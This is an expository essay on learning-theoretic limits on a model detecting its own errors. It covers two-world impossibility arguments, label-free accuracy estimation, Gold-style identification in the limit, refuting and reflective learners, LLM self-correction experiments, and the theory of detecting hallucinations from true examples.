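# Learning-theoretic limits on a model detecting its own errors

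## What it means for a learner to detect its own errors

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies what an algorithm can learn from data and how much data it needs. One question in the field is whether a model, or a second program that inspects it, can find the model's errors after training, when nobody who knows the right answers is available. Some theorems prove that no method can do this, while others prove that a method exists. These results are consistent because they start from different assumptions and often answer different questions.

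A wildlife survey might train a classifier to label photographs from automatic cameras as "fox" or "dog". It then uses the classifier to label 1,000 new photographs that no person has looked at.

The correct name for a photograph is its *label*. The *learner* is the algorithm that turned the survey's old, labelled photographs into the classifier. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) points out that a learner is never given the rule that ties photographs to labels, so it cannot calculate the true error, which is how often its classifier will be wrong on new photographs. It can only calculate the training error, the share of old photographs that the classifier gets wrong. The training error can be much lower than the true error. The book gives the example of a classifier that memorises its training set and gives a default answer to everything else, so that its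 training error is zero and its true error is one half.

The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules that the learner considers possible. For this task, a very small class would contain only rules that call an animal a fox exactly when the redness of its fur, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds some threshold, and the learner would have to find the threshold. The problem is *realizable* if the true rule is in the hypothesis class, which it would not be if grey foxes lived in the survey area.

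*External feedback* is information about correctness that cannot be computed from the model's inputs, outputs and parameters. A ranger's label of "dog" on a photograph is external feedback for an image classifier. The classifier's confidence score, a second pass over the photograph and a vote among ten copies of the classifier are not external feedback, because they can all be computed from what the model already has. *Self-monitoring* is judging the model's outputs without external feedback.

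### Three questions about the same answers

Someone who asks whether the classifier can detect its errors may want to know whether its answer on photograph 417 is wrong, what share of its 1,000 answers is wrong, or whether it is ever wrong. On a finite batch, a correct verdict on every photograph would give the share, and the share would settle whether there are any errors. But knowing that there are errors does not give the share, and knowing the share does not generally identify which answers are wrong.

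*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines success separately for estimating a model's accuracy and for identifying which of its answers are wrong. An accuracy estimate is good if it is close to the true accuracy. A set of flagged inputs is good if it has few mismatches with the set of inputs the model got wrong, where a mismatch is either an unflagged wrong answer or a flagged right one. Suppose a model mislabels 300 photographs and a detector flags 300 others. The number of flags gives the correct accuracy, but there are 600 mismatches, the most possible with 300 errors and 300 flags.

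Theorists usually ask whether a model ever makes an error in an unlimited stream of outputs. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) require a detector to eventually settle on the correct answer to whether a language model produces any falsehood. One false statement in a billion makes the answer yes, and the detector need not identify it. A related question is whether a learner can tell that it has finished learning. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) describes settings in which every wrong hypothesis eventually meets a counterexample but nothing ever confirms the right one, so a learner can reach the truth without being able to know that it has.

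### The two-world argument

Most of the impossibility proofs in this field are variations on one short argument. Suppose that two states of affairs are both possible. In the clean world the classifier has named all 1,000 animals correctly. In the faulty world it has named 700 correctly and 300 wrongly. The photographs are the same in both worlds, pixel for pixel, and so are the classifier's parameters, its outputs and its confidence scores. The old training photographs and their labels are the same too. The worlds differ only in what 300 of the new animals really are. (Perhaps those 300 photographs show a reddish animal from behind, at a distance, which no training photograph does.)

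Now take any procedure that estimates the share of wrong answers without labels, and call its estimate *e*. The procedure can be as clever and as slow as one likes; it can be the classifier itself, run a thousand times over. Its input is identical in both worlds, so *e* is the same number in both. The true share is 0 in the clean world and 0.3 in the faulty one, and

|*e* − 0| + |*e* − 0.3| ≥ 0.3

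whatever *e* may be. At least one of the two distances is therefore 0.15 or more. The safest estimate is 0.15 exactly, and it is off by 0.15 in both worlds. Tossing coins doesn't help, because a randomised procedure has the same distribution of estimates in both worlds and the inequality carries over to its average errors.

More photographs don't help either. *Shape without scale* (2026), a preprint on a different measurement problem, uses the same inequality to show that when two truths give identical observations, the bound stays at half the gap between them for every sample size. With a million photographs, 30% of them doubtful in this way, the survey would still be off by 0.15 in one of the worlds.

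Statisticians have a more general version, Le Cam's two-point method. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) describes it as looking for two truths that lie far apart yet produce nearly indistinguishable observations. Because the observations still differ slightly, enough data can always tell the two apart. Zhao notes, for example, that it takes thousands of flips to tell a coin that lands heads 49% of the time from one that does so 51% of the time. The survey's problem, by contrast, is of the kind that Zhao puts at the bottom of a five-level scale of feedback, where competing hypotheses produce the same observations and no amount of data separates them.

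A detector that cannot tell the clean world from the faulty one also cannot reliably judge single photographs. If it flags one of the 300 doubtful photographs, it raises a false alarm in the clean world, and if it doesn't, it misses an error in the faulty world. It therefore makes 300 mistakes across the two worlds, with at least 150 in one of them. It also cannot reliably determine whether the classifier makes any errors at all, because the correct answer is no in the clean world and yes in the faulty one.

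Other pairs of worlds leave more questions answerable. If the classifier has made 300 errors in both worlds, but on different photographs, it can know its share of errors but not which of its answers are wrong. A proof that one question cannot be answered may therefore not apply to the others, so one has to check which pair of worlds it uses.

### What the argument needs

The argument assumes that the two worlds produce the same observations, that both are possible, and that the procedure is required to do well in both. If we drop either of the last two assumptions, the impossibility no longer follows.

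The redness rule shows how an assumption can rule out a possible world. Suppose the reddest dog in the training set scores 0.60 and the least red fox 0.62. If the problem is realizable, the true threshold lies between those two values. A learner that picks its own threshold in the same gap can go wrong only on photographs that score between 0.60 and 0.62. If 12 of the 1,000 photographs do, the classifier has made at most 12 errors, so the share of wrong answers is at most 0.012 and the faulty world with its 300 errors is impossible. The other 988 answers are certainly right. Whether the classifier has made *any* error remains open, so here it is easier to bound the share of errors than to answer the yes-or-no question. These conclusions require no new labels, but they depend on the redness rule. If the forest also contains grey foxes, the same calculation still gives a bound, but the true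 share of errors may be far above it.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that one can recover the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new unlabelled data exactly when the assumptions leave only one way in which the labels can depend on the inputs. Assumptions about several classifiers together can also make it possible to estimate accuracy without labels. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) estimates each classifier's accuracy from the predictions alone, under the standard assumption that the classifiers are independent. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses logical constraints. For example, if no animal is both a fox and a dog, but a fox classifier and a dog classifier both return a positive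 result for the same photograph, at least one of them is wrong, though this contradiction alone doesn't show which.

The two-world argument doesn't apply to tasks where the correct answer is the same in every possible world, as in arithmetic. Since 17 × 24 is always 408, a model that outputs 398 has all the information it needs to detect its mistake, but hasn't done the necessary computation.

The premise that the procedure must do well in both worlds is easier to overlook. Suppose the people running the survey have reason to think the clean world is nineteen times as likely as the faulty one. If they estimate the share of errors as 0, they will be off by 0.3 one time in twenty, for an average error of 0.015, a tenth of the figure in the theorem. The theorem still holds, because they have only accepted the risk that the faulty world is the real one, in which case their estimate is still off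 by 0.3.

### Feedback once and feedback on every answer

With external feedback, a different step of the argument fails, because the observations no longer match. If a ranger draws ten of the 1,000 photographs at random and labels them, the chance of finding no error in the faulty world is about 0.7 to the tenth power, or 3%. For finer estimates, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use Hoeffding's inequality. With *m* independent draws, the chance that the share of errors in the sample differs from the true share by more than *ε* is at most 2 exp(−2*mε*²). For 200 draws and a margin of ten percentage points, this bound is less than 4%.

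The survey receives the ranger's labels only once. They show roughly how many of these 1,000 answers are wrong, but not whether the answer for photograph 417 is wrong, unless the ranger happened to draw it. They apply to next month's photographs only if those resemble this month's. Training labels are also one-time feedback, as are the known errors on which an engineer trains a detector. Such feedback can still make error detection possible. In the setting of Karbasi and colleagues, a detector trained only on true statements must fail for most collections of candidate truths, but one that also receives statements marked false can succeed for every countable collection.

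Compilers and proof checkers provide continuing feedback by checking each answer while the model is in use, and Zhao puts them at the top of the scale. A proof checker determines whether a proof is valid without any contribution from the model's self-monitoring. Researchers have sometimes confused this kind of external checking with self-monitoring. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, note that two well-known "self-correction" systems, Reflexion and RCI, used the true answers to decide when to stop revising.

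### Worst cases and usual cases

A *worst-case guarantee* holds for every truth in the hypothesis class, including the least favourable. The two-world argument refutes guarantees of this kind, and so does the No-Free-Lunch theorem, which repeats that argument many times. In the proof by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, a learner sees the labels of *m* random draws from a pool of 2*m* photographs, so at least *m* photographs stay unseen. For any unseen photograph, one can pair off all possible labellings of the pool so that the two in each pair differ only on that photograph. Both produce the same training data, so the learner gives the same answer under both and is wrong under exactly one. Averaged over all labellings, the learner therefore errs on half of the unseen photographs, which is at least a quarter of the pool. Some labelling must be at least as bad as this average, so every learner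 has a truth on which its expected error is a quarter or more, even though another learner could have got that truth perfectly right.

But most labellings on that list are noise, with the labels "fox" and "dog" assigned at random to near-identical photographs, and no forest produces them. A worst-case impossibility result shows that every method fails in some cases, but not how often those cases occur.

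Garg and colleagues use a model's confidence to estimate its error rate on new data. Their method picks a confidence threshold on labelled data so that the share of answers below it equals the known share of errors. The share of answers below the same threshold on new data is then the estimated error rate. Across a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues also prove that the method "must fail" on some kinds of change in the data. Success on many kinds of photograph is therefore a good reason to try the method on another kind, but doesn't guarantee that it will work there.

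### Detecting an error and correcting it

If the only possible labels are fox and dog, an animal wrongly called a fox must be a dog, so detecting the error is enough to correct it. With a hundred possible species, knowing that a label is wrong still leaves 99 candidates. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) therefore treats three tasks as separate: noticing that a solution contains an error, finding the step where it occurs, and producing a correct solution.

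Language models can be much better at repairing an error than at locating it. In the 2023 experiments of Tyen and colleagues, the best of five models, GPT-4, located the first mistake in a chain of reasoning (or correctly reported that there was none) only 53% of the time. Models did well at repairing the answer when they were given the true location. Telling a model only that its answer is wrong helps less. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model given only that information fixed 16.9% of its errors.

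Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Google's Gemma 3 27B some 7,200 trivia questions, had it judge each of its own answers, and then let it answer again. Their percentages work out to about 755 right answers and 245 wrong ones per 1,000 questions. The model rejected about 15 of the right answers and 78 of the wrong ones, so a rejection usually meant a real error, but the model missed about 167 errors. It nearly always changed the wrong answers it rejected. Changed answers were right only about 28 to 40% of the time, at much the same rate whether or not the model had detected the error. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

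In Li's tests on school mathematics, Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired 29% when asked to check its work, while GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and repaired 27%. A model can repair an error without noticing it by solving the problem again. The detection figures are somewhat suspect, because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, and a model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100%. The study is also small, and the models are old.

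False alarms matter most when a model is usually right. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and that a second attempt corrects 30 of the 100 errors. If it also spoils one in 30 of the correct answers, accuracy stays the same. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) finds that existing systems can spoil more answers than they correct when they have no true answers to check against.

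## Learners that report when a problem exceeds their ability

The fox-and-dog classifier learned once, from a fixed set of photographs. *Language Identification in the Limit*, published by E. Mark Gold in 1967, describes a learner that receives an endless sequence of examples and may change its hypothesis after each one. Gold developed the model partly to study how children learn to speak. A child hears sentence after sentence, keeps revising its idea of the grammar, and at some point gets it right, but receives no signal that it has. Later theorists asked when a learner can tell that it has succeeded, or that it never will.

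### Settling on the truth without knowing it

In Gold's model, the truth is a set, such as the grammatical sentences of a language, and the hypothesis class is a collection of such sets. The learner receives only positive examples, which are members of the true set, and gets no information about what lies outside it. The examples arrive one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, and every member eventually appears. After each example, the learner names a hypothesis. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, give Gold's criterion of success, which requires the learner to name the same true hypothesis forever from some point on. The learner identifies the class in the limit if it succeeds for every set in the class, whatever the order of the examples.

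Suppose the class consists of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the first examples are 12, 18 and 30. Their greatest common divisor is 6, so the learner guesses "multiples of 6". If the correct answer is the multiples of 3, an odd number such as 15 must eventually appear, and the divisor falls to 3. In general, if the correct answer is the multiples of *i*, then *i* itself must eventually appear, after which the divisor remains *i* and the guess doesn't change. Each change at least halves the divisor, so a learner whose first example is 12 changes its guess at most three times.

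But the learner cannot tell which change is the last. The numbers 12, 18 and 30 are multiples of 6, but they are also multiples of 3, 2 and 1, and a thousand more multiples of 6 would leave all four possibilities open. The two-world argument applies here with four worlds instead of two. The learner can be certain only if the divisor falls to 1, because it can't fall any further. *Means-Ends Epistemology* credits the philosopher Charles Peirce with the idea that inquiry succeeds by settling on the truth, even though the inquirer may never be certain of it.

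*Finite identification* is stricter, requiring the learner to announce its success once and be right. In *Learning Recursive Functions*, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) treat the learner as permanently committed the first time it names the same hypothesis twice in a row. No learner can finitely identify the class of multiples. If the truth is the multiples of 6, the learner must commit after finitely many examples, but those examples could also begin a list of all whole numbers, in which case it would make the same commitment and be wrong. To commit safely, it needs a finite set of examples that fits no other hypothesis in the class. The number 1 is enough to identify the multiples of 1, but no such set exists for the multiples of 6.

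With negative examples, however, the learner can stop once it is told, for instance, that 6 is in the set and that 2 and 3 are not. Since 6 is in the set, the set must be the multiples of 1, 2, 3 or 6. The absence of 2 rules out the multiples of 1 and of 2, and the absence of 3 rules out the multiples of 3, so only the multiples of 6 remain.

### A class that no learner can identify

No learner can identify, from positive examples, the class that contains the set of all natural numbers and, for every *n*, the set {1, …, *n*}. Suppose some learner could. If its examples are the number 1 repeated, they form a complete list of the members of {1}, so it must eventually guess {1}. Once it does, the examples switch to 2, repeated until the learner guesses {1, 2}, which it must do because the examples now list that set. They then switch to 3, and so on. The resulting list contains every natural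 number, so it is a valid list for the set of all natural numbers. But the learner keeps changing its guess on this list and never settles on that set, which contradicts the assumption that it identifies the class.

The proof applies to any learner, however much computing power it has, but it needs both parts of the class. Without the infinite set, a learner could succeed by guessing {1, …, *m*}, where *m* is the largest number so far. The difficulty is that a positive example can contradict a hypothesis that is too small, but never one that contains the whole true set and more.

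Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which a learner can avoid this trap, and published it in 1980. Every set *L* in the class must have a finite subset *T*, its *tell-tale*, such that no set *L*′ in the class satisfies

*T* ⊆ *L*′ ⊊ *L*.

Once all of *T* has appeared, no proper subset of *L* in the class fits the examples. (If the learner is a computer program, there must also be a procedure that lists the members of *T*, given *L*.) The learner can then go through a fixed list of hypotheses and output the first one that fits the examples and whose tell-tale has already appeared. If that hypothesis is wrong, the true set has a member outside it, which will eventually appear among the examples and contradict it.

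The class of multiples meets the tell-tale condition. For example, {6} is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because the only sets in the class that contain 6 are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and none of these is a proper subset of the multiples of 6. In the other class, {*n*} is a tell-tale for {1, …, *n*}, but the set of all natural numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers with largest member *m* is contained in {1, …, *m*}, which is a proper subset of the natural numbers. Karbasi and colleagues' impossibility result on hallucination detection depends on the same condition.

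However, a tell-tale doesn't make the learner certain. After seeing 6, the learner can rule out every candidate set smaller than the multiples of 6, but not the multiples of 3.

A small change to a class can determine whether a learner can identify it from positive examples. Gold showed that no class containing all finite sets of strings and at least one infinite set is identifiable this way. This rules out the regular languages, roughly the sets that a text editor's search patterns can describe. Lange and colleagues also report Angluin's results on simpler patterns, built only by joining blocks of letters and repeating them. A learner can identify this class if repeated blocks must occur at least once, but not if they may also be missing and the alphabet has at least two letters.

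The class containing every set {1, …, *n*} and the set of all natural numbers becomes easy to learn with negative examples. The learner guesses "all natural numbers" until it is given a number outside the set, and then guesses every number below the smallest such number so far.

### When the truth lies outside the class

Suppose the examples repeat 12, 18, 30 forever. The true set is {12, 18, 30}, which isn't the set of all multiples of any number. The learner settles on the multiples of 6 and never corrects the error. Gold's definition allows this, because it only sets requirements for true sets inside the class.

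Yasuhito Mukouchi and Setsuo Arikawa proposed a stronger requirement in 1993: the learner must either identify the truth or, after finitely many examples, stop and announce that it cannot. Almost no class of sets has such a learner when the examples are all positive. Jain, Kinber and colleagues (2001), in *Refutable Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*, note that the class cannot contain any infinite set. If it contained an infinite set *L*, every finite subset *F* of *L* would also have to be in the class. Otherwise, the learner would have to refuse at some point while reading a list of *F*, but the examples up to that point could also begin a list of *L*, which the learner is not allowed to refuse. With all its finite subsets in the class, *L* has no tell-tale, so the class fails Angluin's condition.

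Steffen Lange and Phil Watson relaxed the requirement so that the learner has to refuse only when the examples seen so far fit no hypothesis. If we remove the multiples of 1 from the class, a learner can do this by refusing when the greatest common divisor of the examples falls to 1, as it does after 12, 18 and 35. It still settles on the multiples of 6 when the list repeats 12, 18 and 30.

The prospects are better for learning functions. Here the truth is a rule, computable by some program, that assigns a whole number to each of 0, 1, 2 and so on. The learner sees the values in order and names programs as its guesses at the rule. Each value also serves as a negative example, because it rules out every other value for the same input. The remaining difficulty is that a program may run forever on some input, and a learner waiting for its output can't in general tell a slow program from one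 that will never finish.

A *reliable* learner never settles on a wrong program. If it cannot learn a function, it keeps changing its hypothesis forever. Eliana Minicozzi, Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum developed this notion in the 1970s. In *Refinements of Inductive Inference by Popperian and Reliable Machines*, Case, Jain and Ngo Manguelle (1994) describe the aim as not misleading people by converging to bad programs. A program that gives even one wrong value counts as wrong, but the learner need not identify that value.

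The functions of *finite support*, which are 0 from some point on, have a simple reliable learner. It always guesses that all later values will be 0. Its guess stops changing once the last non-zero value has appeared, but never settles if non-zero values keep coming.

Another class shows that requiring reliability reduces what a learner can learn. Call a function *self-describing* if its first value is the number of a program that computes the whole function (programs are text, so they can be numbered). A learner for this class reads the first value, names that program and never changes its answer. On any other function its answer is wrong, because the program it names doesn't compute that function. No reliable learner can learn every self-describing function.

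The proof forces a learner to keep changing its guess. Suppose a learner identifies all functions of finite support, and consider any finite sequence of values. If the sequence continues with zeros forever, the learner must settle on some program. If it continues with a 1 and then zeros forever, the learner must settle on a different program, because the function is different. At least one of these programs differs from the learner's current guess, so a mechanical search will always find more values that make the guess change. Repeating the search produces a computable function on which the learner never settles, so no learner can identify all computable functions.

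A program can also use its own number, by a standard theorem of computability theory. So we can set the constructed function's first value to the number of the program that constructs it. The function is then self-describing, and the learner still fails on it. Therefore no single learner identifies both the self-describing functions and those of finite support.

Two reliable learners, by contrast, can always be combined into one. The combined learner runs both, follows whichever has changed its hypothesis less often, and attaches that learner's number of changes to the hypothesis. If either learner settles, the combined learner settles on a correct program. If neither does, the attached number keeps rising, so the combined learner never settles. The self-describing functions therefore have no reliable learner, because combining it with the one for functions of finite support would give a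 single learner for both classes, which the construction has just shown to be impossible.

Case and colleagues find that the price rises steeply if the learner must also avoid settling on functions that no program can compute.

### Learners that refuse

A reliable learner signals failure only by never settling, and nobody can watch it for ever. Jain and colleagues study learners that may output a refusal symbol in place of a program, so that a user could respond by changing the learner or its hypothesis class, or by asking less of it. They compare three rules for what must happen on a function the learner can't identify:

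- *one-shot refusal*: at some point the learner refuses and never takes it back, and it never refuses a function that it can identify;
- *weak refusal*: the learner may refuse and retract finitely often, but must end by refusing for good;
- *repeated refusal*: the learner refuses infinitely often, possibly with new guesses in between.

Repeated refusal is equivalent to reliability. A reliable learner becomes one that refuses repeatedly if it outputs the refusal symbol whenever its hypothesis changes. Under all three rules, any program the learner settles on is correct.

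Step functions give an example of one-shot refusal. Each function in the class is either 0 forever or 0 up to some point and 1 from then on. The learner guesses "0 forever" until it sees a 1, and then guesses "1 from here on". If the values break this pattern, as in 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, it refuses. A refusal is always justified, because no function in the class fits those values, but a guess might still turn out wrong, since the next value after 0, 0, 1, 1 could be 0.

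Jain, Kinber and colleagues prove in *Learning Recursive Functions Refutably* that each rule in the list covers more classes than the one before it. To separate one-shot from weak refusal, they use the class of functions that are non-zero up to some point and 0 from there on. A weakly refusing learner refuses until the first zero, then guesses "0 from here on", and refuses for good if another non-zero value arrives. A one-shot learner can't handle this class. Any beginning without zeros might belong to a function in the class, so the learner must not refuse it. It would then have to identify every computable function that is never 0. This is as hard as learning all computable functions, since adding 1 to every value turns any computable function into one that is never 0.

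The class of functions of finite support can be learned reliably but not with weak refusal. Weak refusal requires the learner's output to settle on every function, but for any learner of this class, the forcing construction yields a function on which the output never stops changing.

One-shot refusal also works beyond toy classes like the steps. Jain and colleagues apply it to self-describing functions that satisfy an extra condition. The program named by the first value must compute each value in a number of steps no larger than the next value. If the value after *f*(7) is 5,000, the learner runs the program on input 7 for 5,000 steps and refuses if the program hasn't produced *f*(7) by then. The extra condition removes the difficulty with programs that never finish, because the learner can use the next value as a time limit.

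They also characterise the classes that allow one-shot refusal. Such a class must lie inside some identifiable class that has a separate alarm, a program that stays silent on every function in the larger class and eventually goes off on every function outside it. Any learner for the larger class can then refuse when the alarm goes off. Jain and colleagues show that, in general, allowing the final program some wrong values does not make up for a stricter rule about refusing.

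### Learners that judge their own competence

Jantke (1995), in *Reflecting and Self-Confident Inductive Inference Machines*, described learners that assess whether the data so far lie within their competence. Grieser developed this idea into four kinds of reflection in *Reflective Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions* (2002) and a journal article of the same title (2008).

Grieser's lecture slides, *Reflexive Induktive Inferenz rekursiver Funktionen*, give the definitions. A finite beginning is *acceptable* if at least one function in the class starts that way. A second program, the reflection function, accompanies the learner and approves or rejects each beginning. With *reflection in the limit*, it must eventually approve for ever if the function is in the class, and reject for ever if some beginning is unacceptable. It may make any finite number of mistakes first. *Optimistic* reflection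 never rejects an acceptable beginning, *pessimistic* reflection never approves an unacceptable one, and *exact* reflection makes neither mistake. Exact reflection is easy for the steps, where it approves 0, 0, 1, 1 and rejects 0, 0, 1, 1, 0.

These definitions leave a gap because a function can lie outside the class even if each of its beginnings is acceptable. For the class of functions with finite support, every beginning is acceptable, since zeros might follow. A reflection function that always approves is therefore exact, but it also approves every beginning of 1, 1, 1, …, a function that the learner for this class will never get right.

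Jantke's main result is that any class that has a learner with one of Grieser's kinds of reflection can be enlarged into a learnable class in which every beginning is acceptable. The enlargement adds every function that starts with an unacceptable beginning and continues with zeros forever. A learner for the enlarged class follows the old learner while the reflection function accepts the data, and guesses that only zeros follow while it rejects them. Since every beginning is now acceptable, a reflection function that always accepts is exact. For identification in the limit, then, the same classes are learnable with all four kinds of reflection, and each of these classes is also learnable with a reflection function that always accepts.

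Requiring a learner to be reflective rules out some learnable classes. The self-describing functions have no reflective learner, because the forcing construction works in any enlarged class where every beginning is acceptable. But reflection is less restrictive than reliability. Any class with a reliable learner also has a reflective one, since we can add the functions of finite support to the class and then always approve. Jain and colleagues point out that reflective learners can learn richer classes, but that for some of those classes every learner settles on wrong hypotheses for infinitely many functions outside the class. Approval is therefore a weak guarantee, since it means only that the data so far look like something the learner could handle, as the list 12, 18, 30 also does.

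Grieser repeats the comparison for other standards of learning, such as allowing only one hypothesis or requiring hypotheses to fit all the data so far. Some kinds of reflection are equally powerful and others are not, depending on the standard. Adding reflection preserves the ranking of the standards from weaker to stronger, though some become equivalent. The ranking is the same regardless of the order in which the values arrive.

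A learner is automatically reliable if, on any sequence of values, it always names a hypothesis that fits every value so far. If such a learner settles on one program, that program fits each value as it arrives, so the program is right everywhere. The learner's class therefore has a reflective learner too.

### What the results assume

All of these models assume data without errors. A single misprint can make the learner of multiples fail. If a 7 appears by mistake after 12, 18 and 30, the divisor falls to 1, and the learner is wrong in the only case where error-free data would have justified certainty.

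They also assume unlimited time. The list of multiples could repeat 12 a million times before 6 appears. *Means-Ends Epistemology* recalls an old objection to this kind of theory, that convergence in the limit is compatible with any behaviour in the short run. A learner that guesses nonsense for its first billion examples still succeeds if it settles on the truth afterwards.

The guarantees cover every possible order of examples and assume no probabilities for them. This leaves more doubt about 12, 18 and 30 than there would be in many practical settings. If someone drew multiples of 3 at random, with odd and even ones equally likely, the chance that all three were even would be one in eight. For twenty draws, the chance would be less than one in a million, and a learner that knew how the draws were made could rule out the multiples of 3 with very little risk. Gold's learner can't, because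 a list may go on for any length of time before an odd number appears.

For learning functions, Zeugmann and Zilles require that the learner eventually see the correct output for every input. In the wildlife survey, this continuing external feedback would come from a ranger who eventually labels every photograph. A reliable learner changes a wrong hypothesis because a new value contradicts it, and a refusing learner refuses for the same reason. If the values stop, the learner may be left with a hypothesis that later values would have contradicted. The positive results therefore don't carry over to a classifier that nobody is checking. The impossibility proofs still apply, since a learner that fails when it receives every correct value would also fail with fewer of them.

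## Detecting from true examples whether a language model hallucinates

Karbasi and colleagues study a error detector that is separate from the language model it checks, whereas the learners that Gold, Jantke and others studied judge their own hypotheses. The detector receives a growing supply of true statements while it inspects a finished model, and it has to decide whether the model ever produces a false statement, which this field counts as a *hallucination*.

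The setting extends Gold's. The truth *K* is the set of all true statements. It belongs to a known class of candidate truths that is *countable*, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The model is represented only by *G*, the set of everything it might output, and there are no prompts. An adversary picks *K* and *G* and presents the members of *K* one at a time, under Gold's rules. After each example, the detector may ask whether the model can output particular statements. It then answers "clean" if *G* seems to lie inside *K* and "hallucinating" otherwise. The detector succeeds if, for every *K* in the class, every *G* and every order of the examples, its answers are correct from some point on.

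The detector therefore determines only whether the model is ever wrong. A real language model that samples each word from its probabilities gives almost every string of words a tiny chance of being produced. If *G* contained all those strings, practically every model would count as hallucinating. The test is informative only if *G* is a narrower set, such as the outputs above a certain probability.

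### Detection is as hard as identification

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a countable class has a successful detector exactly when some learner can identify the class in the limit from true examples. They do this by showing how to convert such a detector into a learner and vice versa.

Suppose first that a learner identifies the class. The detector passes every example to the learner and treats the learner's current hypothesis as the truth. At step *t*, the detector checks the first *t* statements in a fixed list of all statements. It answers "hallucinating" if the model can output one that lies outside the hypothesis, and "clean" otherwise. The learner eventually settles on *K*. If the model can output a false statement, the detector also reaches that statement eventually, and once both have happened it always answers "hallucinating".

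Suppose a detector sees true examples one at a time and hypothesizes that the truth is all multiples of their greatest common divisor. It answers "hallucinating" if the model can output a number outside that hypothesis, and "clean" otherwise. Let the truth be the even numbers, let the model output the multiples of 4, and let the examples begin 12, 24, 36, 48, 20, 6. After four examples the divisor is still 12, so the detector wrongly answers "hallucinating" because the model can output 4. The fifth example lowers the divisor to 4 and the sixth lowers it to 2, so the answer is "clean" from the fifth example on. For a model that outputs the multiples of 3, the answer would be "hallucinating" at every step, because 3 never fits the hypothesis.

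Karbasi and colleagues use the same class, truth and two models to illustrate the opposite, but their preprint mistakenly states that no detector exists for this class. The set {*i*} is a tell-tale for the multiples of *i*, so the class meets Angluin's condition and their theorem guarantees a detector. The mistake may come from the multiples of 1, which contain every other candidate, so no true example can contradict them. A learner that only crosses out contradicted candidates would be left with several, but the divisor learner names the smallest candidate that fits. The mistake does not affect the theorem.

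For the other half of the proof, suppose that we have a detector and want to identify *K*. True examples eventually rule out every wrong candidate except those that contain all of *K* and more. To remove these, we treat each candidate as a language model that outputs exactly that candidate's members. A candidate larger than *K* is then a hallucinating model, so the detector must eventually reject it, and it must eventually accept *K*. The learner names the lowest-numbered candidate that fits the examples and that the detector currently accepts. Only finitely many candidates come before *K* in the numbering, so after some step all of them have been ruled out and the learner stays with *K*.

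No detector works for the class containing the set of all natural numbers and every set {1, …, *n*} when the model can output every natural number. The model is clean if the truth is the set of all natural numbers, and hallucinates otherwise. The adversary proceeds as in the proof that no learner can identify this class. It repeats 1 until the detector answers "hallucinating", which the detector must eventually do because the truth could be {1}. It then does the same with 2, 3 and so on. The full list contains every natural number, so the correct verdict is "clean", but the detector answers "hallucinating" infinitely often.

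Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detection from true statements alone is impossible for most classes, where "most" informally reflects how few classes meet Angluin's condition. Their detector has unlimited computing power and error-free data, so a detector without these advantages would do no better. They add that the results also hold when examples arrive at random. But other parts of the setting make the task harder than necessary.

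### One statement, or all of them

The impossibility applies to judging all the model's outputs at once. A detector can judge any single statement correctly in the limit by treating it as false until it appears among the true examples and as true from then on. If the statement is true, it eventually appears and the detector is right from that point; if it is false, it never appears and the detector is right from the start. The same rule works for every class, so the detector needs no information about the class.

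The rule extends to any model with finitely many possible outputs. At step *t*, the detector answers "clean" if every model output among the first *t* catalogue entries has already appeared as an example. If all the outputs are true, they will all have appeared after finitely many steps, and the detector will answer "clean" from then on. If one is false, it never appears as an example, so the detector stops answering "clean" once the catalogue reaches it. A model that writes at most a thousand words has finitely many outputs, so the impossibility theorem doesn't, strictly speaking, rule out a detector for it.

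This is of little practical use, because the rule rejects every true statement until someone supplies that exact statement. But it shows why detection is hard in the theorem's setting. If the model has infinitely many true outputs, some will always be missing from the examples supplied so far, and the rule may raise false alarms forever. A detector that was right about every statement at once would have identified *K*, since the statements it accepted would be exactly the members of *K*.

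Karbasi and colleagues suggest a less demanding task for future work, in which the detector decides only whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold. This task is still impossible in the case above. If a model outputs every natural number, the long-run share of false outputs is 0 when the truth is the set of all natural numbers and 1 when it is {1, …, *n*}. The adversary's strategy therefore makes the detector fail for any threshold between 0 and 1.

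The milder task is trivial for another class, which consists of the set of all natural numbers and every set missing exactly one of them, such as every number except 7. This class has no detector. Any finite collection of examples leaves out some number that might be the missing one, so the set of all natural numbers has no tell-tale. But a model that outputs every number makes at most one error, so we know its long-run share of errors is zero whichever set is the true one, even though no method can determine from true examples whether it makes any error at all.

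### What a true statement rules out

In both impossible classes, some candidate truths are subsets of others. Whether this happens can depend on what counts as a statement. Suppose every statement has a negation and each candidate truth contains exactly one of the two. If two candidates differ, some statement belongs to one and its negation to the other, so neither candidate is a subset of the other. Angluin's condition then holds, even with empty tell-tales, and every countable class of this kind has a detector that needs only true examples.

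A true negation gives a detector the same information as a labelled error. For example, "Lyon is not the capital of France" shows that any model that can output "Lyon is the capital of France" hallucinates. Learners of functions can also learn about errors from true examples.

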